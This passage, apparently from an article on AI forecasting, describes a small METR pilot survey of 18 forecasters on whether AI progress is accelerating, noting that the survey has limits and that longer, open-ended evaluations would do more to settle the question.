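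In the pilot, a hypothetical panel of experts would decide when two very different models are equally capable by comparing their economic value, using benchmarks and other evidence. This avoids relying on one index, but the panel's members could disagree about whether the acceleration had happened. Some participants also seemed to interpret the questions differently from the organisers.

The pilot surveyed only 18 people, so the medians could easily have been different, and answers to some questions varied by several orders of magnitude. METR treats the results as suggestive. The list of conditions is more useful, because the forecasters said in advance which evidence would change their views. Judging by their answers, an evaluation built from month-long, open-ended projects would do more to settle the disagreement about acceleration than another set of tasks that can be done in a day.
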